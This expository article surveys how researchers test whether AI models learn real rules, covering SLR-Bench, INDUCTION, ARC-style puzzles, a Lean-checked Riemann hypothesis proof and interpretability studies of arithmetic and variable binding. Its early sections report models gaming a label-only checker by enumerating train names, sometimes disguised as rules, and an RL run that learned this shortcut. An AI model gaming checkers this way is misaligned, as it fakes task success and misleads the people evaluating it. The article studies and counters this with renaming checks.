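*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLR-Bench, a benchmark based on an old puzzle about trains. A generator picks a hidden rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". It then creates trains with random cars and uses the rule to label each train eastbound or westbound. The model is given the labels and the facts about each train, and is prompted to write the shortest rule that separates the two groups in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The benchmark has 20 levels with 50 test tasks each, and higher levels have more trains and longer rules.

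The model's answer, *H*, is correct if *H* and the facts, *B*, together imply that every eastbound train goes east and do not imply this for any westbound train. The group called the checker that applies this condition a "perfect symbolic judge". It makes no mistakes about the labels, but the condition does not restrict how *H* produces them.

### Renaming the objects and checking again

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) added a second check. They renamed every train and car in the task, left attributes such as "red" and "short" unchanged, and ran the model's original answer on the renamed version. The table shows what happens to a rule and to a list in a task with two trains.

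| | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has a red car, train1 has a blue car | t1 has a red car, t2 has a blue car |
| Correct labels | train0 east, train1 west | t1 east, t2 west |
| Rule: "a train goes east if it has a red car" | Correct | Correct |
| List: "train0 goes east" | Correct | Wrong, because nothing implies that t1 goes east |

The list passes the first check because Prolog treats as false anything it cannot prove, so train1 counts as westbound. The renamed task has no train0, and the list does not include t1.

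Because the model answers only once, a failure can't come from difficulty with unfamiliar names or from variation between runs, as it can when evaluators rename the question. But the tester has to choose the right names to change. Replacing "red" in the facts but not in the answer would make the real rule fail too.

Some lists are easy to spot. For one task, GPT-5-mini wrote `eastbound(train0)`, `eastbound(train1)` and so on up to `train9`. GPT-5 once wrote a less obvious list, which says that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of a series of other named cars. This has the form of a rule, so a checker that rejected only bare lists would accept it. Helff and colleagues suspect that training pressure pushes models to disguise such lists. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires an answer of the form "a train is eastbound if ...", and the model followed that format.

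*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests checking whether an instruction would still be correct if every test case were replaced. This criterion was developed for instructions that a program adds to an AI agent's prompt. It is better than banning specific values, which would be too crude because "red" is also a specific value.

### Which models wrote lists

Helff and colleagues ran both checks on 1,000 tasks. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program checks the model's answers, and training makes answers that pass more likely. Models trained without it wrote no lists. The next table gives percentages for the 250 tasks in the five hardest levels. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the score under a checker that looks only at the labels.

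| Model | Correct under both checks | Correct only with the original names | Correct by labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | under 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
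| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only the labels counted, GPT-5-nano would rank first and GPT-5 third. But GPT-5-nano scores 2% on these levels in the leaderboard that Helff and colleagues published with the benchmark, so they probably did not count lists as correct, even though their description of the checker mentions only the labels.

Across all levels, GPT-5-mini wrote 0 lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the paper's own table). Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra computation to find ways around the checker. But the extra effort also produced many more real rules. On the harder half of the levels, GPT-5-mini went from solving about 85 of 500 tasks under both checks to solving about 295.

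Lists were much more common on difficult tasks. Together, the models wrote 40 on the easier half of the levels and 458 on the harder half. GPT-5-nano wrote 368 of them, but the other models show the same pattern, with about 4 lists on the easier half and 128 on the harder. Models may fall back on a list when they can't find a rule.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The Ministral models, which reason in writing but had no reinforcement learning, wrote no lists. However, only about half of their answers were valid Prolog, which left fewer chances to find one. Two Olmo 3 models that did have reinforcement learning also wrote no lists, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which continued the same training for longer, wrote 13.

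### Two training runs with different checkers

A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They took two copies of Olmo-3-7B from before its reinforcement learning and trained both on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy based on the labels of the original examples and the other based on the labels after renaming, and kept everything else the same.

In the first run, the group also tracked the score under the renaming check, which did not count towards the reward. The reward for the original labels and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the other score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

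Rewarding a model only for correct labels can therefore teach it to write lists instead of rules, and a small change to the checker can prevent this. The experiment used one fairly small model, and all the results come from one benchmark about trains. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in mathematical or causal reasoning.

### Rules that fit only the given examples

Renaming objects detects only answers that refer to them by name. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by its attributes, as in "it has a red car and two short ones, or a blue car and a long one, or ...". This answer still lists the trains one by one, but renaming them doesn't affect it.

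*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measured how often this kind of answer fails on new cases. Each problem in the main version shows 4 to 10 small worlds, each with 5 to 12 objects, two properties (P and Q) and two relations (R and S). Some objects are labeled, and the model must write one formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. For example, ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) picks out each object x that stands in relation R to something with property P. The formulas cannot contain object names, so they would all pass the renaming check.

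The generator starts from a planted formula and keeps a pool of about 1,500 competing formulas. To make the worlds informative, it accepts a new world only if that world rules out at least one remaining competitor. Many other formulas can still fit the labels, so Batzoglou counts a formula only if its tree has at most 25 more nodes than the planted formula's, and also tests formulas on five new worlds per problem, labelled by the planted formula.

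The table shows results for four models, in percent. The last two columns cover only formulas that were correct on the given worlds, and "short" means the formula has at most one more node than the planted formula.

| Model | Correct on the given worlds | Correct and within the length limit | New worlds matched by short formulas | New worlds matched by longer formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 97.6 | 41.1 |
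| GPT-5.2 | 43.7 | 19.5 | 88.7 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 92.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4 | 33.9 | 93.6 | 56.9 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 look equally good on the given worlds, but more than half of GPT-5.2's correct formulas exceed the length limit. Longer formulas might do worse on new worlds because models write them for harder problems, so Batzoglou compared formulas of different lengths for the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the planted formula. The compact formulas matched 86.9% of the new worlds, and the very long ones matched 12.5%.

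Both safeguards can also reject good answers. A long formula may be logically equivalent to the planted one, which may not be the shortest possible. New worlds are a fair test only if the examples point to the planted formula. In another version of the benchmark, a formula must match the labels in some worlds and fail to match them in others. Even the short correct formulas in that version matched only 7% to 17% of the new worlds they were supposed to match. Batzoglou attributes this to the many different formulas that satisfy the examples, which mean a model can fail even when its rule fits the examples as well as the planted one does.

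Batzoglou also ran a small pilot on 30 problems that renamed the symbols in each question, for example changing P to "Foo" and R to "Blorp". Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.3%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a change of two problems in each case. The smallest drop that would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test is 20 points, which requires a model to lose six problems and gain none. The pilot can therefore rule out a collapse in accuracy but not a moderate effect.

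### Rules written in English

People may have to judge a rule that a model states in ordinary language. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) judged models' rules for puzzles in which a solver sees how a few coloured grids change and applies the same change to a new grid. The models received the colours as numbers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fit all the examples, but it relied on arbitrary colour codes and produced the wrong grid.

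An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles in this text format, compared with 73% for people, but the models' rules expressed the intended idea considerably less often than people's. When the models saw images instead, they got far fewer grids right, yet a substantial share of their rules captured the idea. Grading only the grids therefore overestimated the models on text and underestimated them on images. Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules wrong, because those rules fit every example shown.

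### Checking every step of a proof

A tester can add only a finite number of new cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) argues that success on such a set does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule. A proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, the first *n* odd numbers seem to add up to *n*², since 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Checking a thousand sums doesn't prove that the next one fits the pattern. But the odd number after the first *n* is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so if the pattern holds for one *n*, it holds for the next. It holds for 1, and therefore for every *n*.

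*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The largest recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude.

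A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

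The communities also had to confirm that the code proves the right statement, because checking the steps cannot show this. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers if *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A formal proof can also be valid but establish less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches a statement that experts had already vetted.

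The proof shows that AI can produce very long, valid symbolic work, so failures on small logic problems are no reason to think that such work is beyond AI in general. But the proof does not show that a model with a high benchmark score has learned the benchmark's rule. The proof's validity does not depend on the model's reliability, because a checker can reject the model's wrong steps, however many there are. The proof also concerns particular theorems, whereas people use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on problems that nobody has checked.

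A proof could support that prediction if it were about the model's rule. In INDUCTION, for example, a proof that a model's formula is equivalent to the planted one would cover every possible world, including those the tester never generated. But it would not apply to the formula the model writes for the next problem.

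## Looking inside the network for the rule

Most networks output only answers, so a tester has to infer the procedure that produced them. Charton inferred the divisor procedure from outputs alone, but his model made many systematic errors. A network that is right on every test case has no errors to study, and its answers fit both the rule and any shortcut that agrees with the rule on those cases.

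Looking at a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input, can help determine whether it has learned the rule or a surface pattern. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

### Reading activations and changing them

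A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. If a network adds 347 and 231, for example, a probe might predict the last digit of the answer from the activations in one layer.

A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but the network may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several reasons for caution. Some probes score well even on randomly assigned labels, because they memorise the labels. Probes can also extract a lot of information from networks with random weights. In one experiment, a probe could learn to predict a property that was useless for the network's task because it never varied in the training data.

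In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect on its answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that handle one digit of a sum. In one example, the model is given 347 + 231 = 578, but the activations of its units-digit neurons are replaced with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer becomes 573, with only the last digit taken from the second problem. In 200 such tests per digit, the answer changed exactly as intended in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

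Probing activations and swapping them can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. Probes could read the count from some activations in the last layer, but swapping these no longer affected the answer. Swapping some activations in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes could read little about the count from them.

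Interventions can mislead too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a strong change may damage other information in the network, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. A change in the network's output to the specific answer predicted beforehand, such as 573, is much better evidence because random damage would rarely produce it.

### Arithmetic with many narrow detectors

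In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used interventions to find out how four language models calculate with two numbers. They focused on Llama 3 8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so must produce the entire answer at once.

They took problems the model had solved, such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A component matters if the replacement makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The later MLP layers, which process each position separately, then produce the answer there.

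To measure how much these components explain, the group replaced the activations of all other components with their averages and calculated

faithfulness = (*N*(circuit) − *N*(nothing)) / (*N*(model) − *N*(nothing)).

Here *N* is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token, and "nothing" means that every component has average activations. The result averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as 96% of the model's performance, but it is not the percentage of answers that were correct, since a correct answer can score almost as high as the top token without being the top token.

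About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others depend on the range of one input, on a remainder or on a pattern of digits. Together, these neurons can single out an answer. For example, if one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, only 158 gets a higher score from all three.

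Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on the problems that heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

These heuristics are narrow, but they do not seem to depend on notation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a shared set of neurons for sums written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They attribute the failures to different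 activation states of the same circuit. However, the copied activations came from late layers, after the model had already found the answer, so copying them may simply have transferred the answer.

The detectors may also be more organized than they look. Baeumel and colleagues point out that a neuron that detects results from 900 to 999 also detects the hundreds digit 9. They found one such neuron in their hundreds group and a detector for even results in their units group. They suggest that the heuristics may be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure, though they inspected only a small selection of neurons.

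Column addition also needs carries, so the group ran 347 + 231 again and replaced the units neurons' activations with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so these neurons pass on the digit but mostly not the carry, which some other part of the model must handle.

Small networks trained on a single task can learn a compact rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network represents numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles, using the same method for every pair.

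### Learning to follow variable assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched a transformer move from a shortcut to something close to a rule. Its task was to read a program and give the value of a variable. A short version might be:

- k = 2
- b = 7
- j = k
- w = j
- What is w?

The answer is 2, because w leads to j, j to k and k to 2. The real programs had 16 assignments and required up to four steps. After training on 450,000 of them, the network scored over 99.9% on new ones. It reached that score in three stages.

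| Training steps | Accuracy | Main behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but not systematically the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | Prefers the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Up to over 99.9% | Follows the chain of assignments |

The second-stage shortcut worked because the generator tended to put the numbers that end long chains in the first few lines. In the example, the shortcut correctly gives 2 for w, but it would also give 2 for b. Six training runs with different random seeds went through the same stages.

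To trace the final procedure, the group ran each program a second time with a different number at the end of the chain, such as k = 5 instead of k = 2. They then copied activations from the second run into the original run, one position and layer at a time. If the answer changed from 2 to 5, the value must have passed through that position and layer. When the answer was not on the first two lines, the value generally moved along the chain over successive layers, from "k = 2" to "j = k" to "w = j". For the longest chains, they could trace only part of this path.

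More precise swaps, which replaced only the part of a vector that encodes a number or a variable name, succeeded in 92% and 87% of cases, respectively. A probe alone would have given a very different impression, because Wu and colleagues' best probe recovered the full list of variable values from the activations at the end of a line only 8.9% of the time. The network does not appear to keep such a list in one place.

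The interventions also showed that the network still used the old shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the network often moved its value directly to the last position after the first layer, without following the chain. The ordinary test could not reveal this problem because all its programs were the same length as those in training. On programs of other lengths, accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later, but when it was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

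The chain-following part generalised well beyond its training. As long as the answer was not on the first two lines, the network could follow chains of up to 13 steps.

### Binding symbols to roles

To follow assignments, a network has to record which value belongs to which variable. More generally, its vectors have to encode which symbol is in which position. If a network represented "AB" by adding a vector for A to a vector for B, "BA" would produce the same sum.

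A tensor product representation, which Smolensky introduced in 1987, avoids this by binding each symbol to its role before adding. For example, suppose the symbols are A = (2, 1) and B = (0, 3), and the roles are "first" = (1, 0) and "second" = (0, 1). Binding multiplies every entry of the symbol's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a two-by-two grid. The table shows each grid as two rows.

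| | "AB" | "BA" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of A and B | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| First symbol bound to "first" | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (3, 0) |
| Second symbol bound to "second" | (0, 0), (0, 3) | (0, 2), (0, 1) |
| Sum of the two grids | (2, 0), (1, 3) | (0, 2), (3, 1) |

The final grids differ, and the first column of each gives back the first symbol. In general, the representation is

*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

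where *f*ᵢ is a symbol's vector, *r*ᵢ is its role's vector and ⊗ is the binding operation. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the individual numbers in a real network need not reveal any of this structure.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that ordinary networks learn such representations without anyone building them in. They fitted this formula to a network's vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the network still answered correctly. Recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters did so at least 99.98% of the time when the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, but they did poorly when every letter had the same role.

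They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They replaced its vectors for each problem in every layer. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks.

The formula also allows precise edits. In −2 + 3 × −4, subtracting the vector for "3 in its role" and adding the one for "8 in the same role" should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and the average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. McCoy and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that the network only approximates a symbolic system.

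This evidence concerns how a network stores a problem, not how it calculates the answer. GPT-OSS could store every number's role correctly and still multiply the numbers with a collection of narrow detectors, so the results are compatible with those of Nikankin and colleagues.

### How far the structure reaches

Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks acquire symbol-like abilities because people train them on the products of symbolic systems, such as language and code. The structure that McCoy and colleagues found fits this view. But if networks have such structure, it is unclear why they often fail on new combinations of familiar parts, as they did on COGS.

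One explanation McCoy and colleagues consider is that the structure may exist only for combinations the network met in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". But the program stores each word separately, so if the training text had never contained "queen", nothing would have put its vector in the right place.

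Their test of new combinations does not settle the question, because they left some pairs of symbol and role out of the data when fitting the formula, but not when training the networks. The formula still predicted these pairs much better than chance, except for GPT-OSS's arithmetic and for standard transformers trained to take letters alternately from the start and end of a list. This is good evidence that the networks combine symbols and roles systematically.

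Wu and colleagues also trained a second network without a tenth of the pairings of variables and numbers, and it performed about as well as the first. Every variable and number still occurred in other pairings, so the test was easier than one with an entirely new variable name.

The kind of training data can also affect which mechanism a network learns. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), transformers trained only on text linked objects to their properties by position in all four runs, while all twelve runs that included images produced a symbolic mechanism. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves for several simplified settings that a transformer can handle longer inputs when its internal behaviour on them can be simulated by its behaviour on shorter training inputs. Training on short inputs may therefore be enough if they already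 produce every kind of internal behaviour that longer inputs do.

### When heuristics cover every case

A set of heuristics that gives the correct answer on every valid input computes the rule, just as counting on fingers does for small sums. On a finite task, such as adding numbers up to 1,000, no test of answers alone could distinguish such heuristics from column addition. Llama 3 8B does not meet this condition because it still makes some errors.

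The difference matters when the numbers get longer. Column addition works at any length because it repeats the same digit sums and carries, but a detector for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions.

One test would be to train a network on additions, omitting those with results from 270 to 330. The remaining additions would still include every digit sum and carry that column addition needs, but they would provide no training examples for a detector for that range. The network should write its answers digit by digit, since otherwise it might fail only because it had never learned to output a token such as "301". A network that solved the omitted additions could still be using other heuristics, such as detectors for remainders or for neighbouring ranges.

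Damaging parts of the network could then distinguish between the remaining explanations. If the network adds by columns, damaging the part that computes 7 + 5 should cause errors wherever that digit sum occurs, whatever the size of the result. Damaging a range detector should cause errors mainly within its range. The range has to include a change in the hundreds digit, as 270 to 330 does, because a detector for 900 to 999 could just be detecting a hundreds digit of 9.
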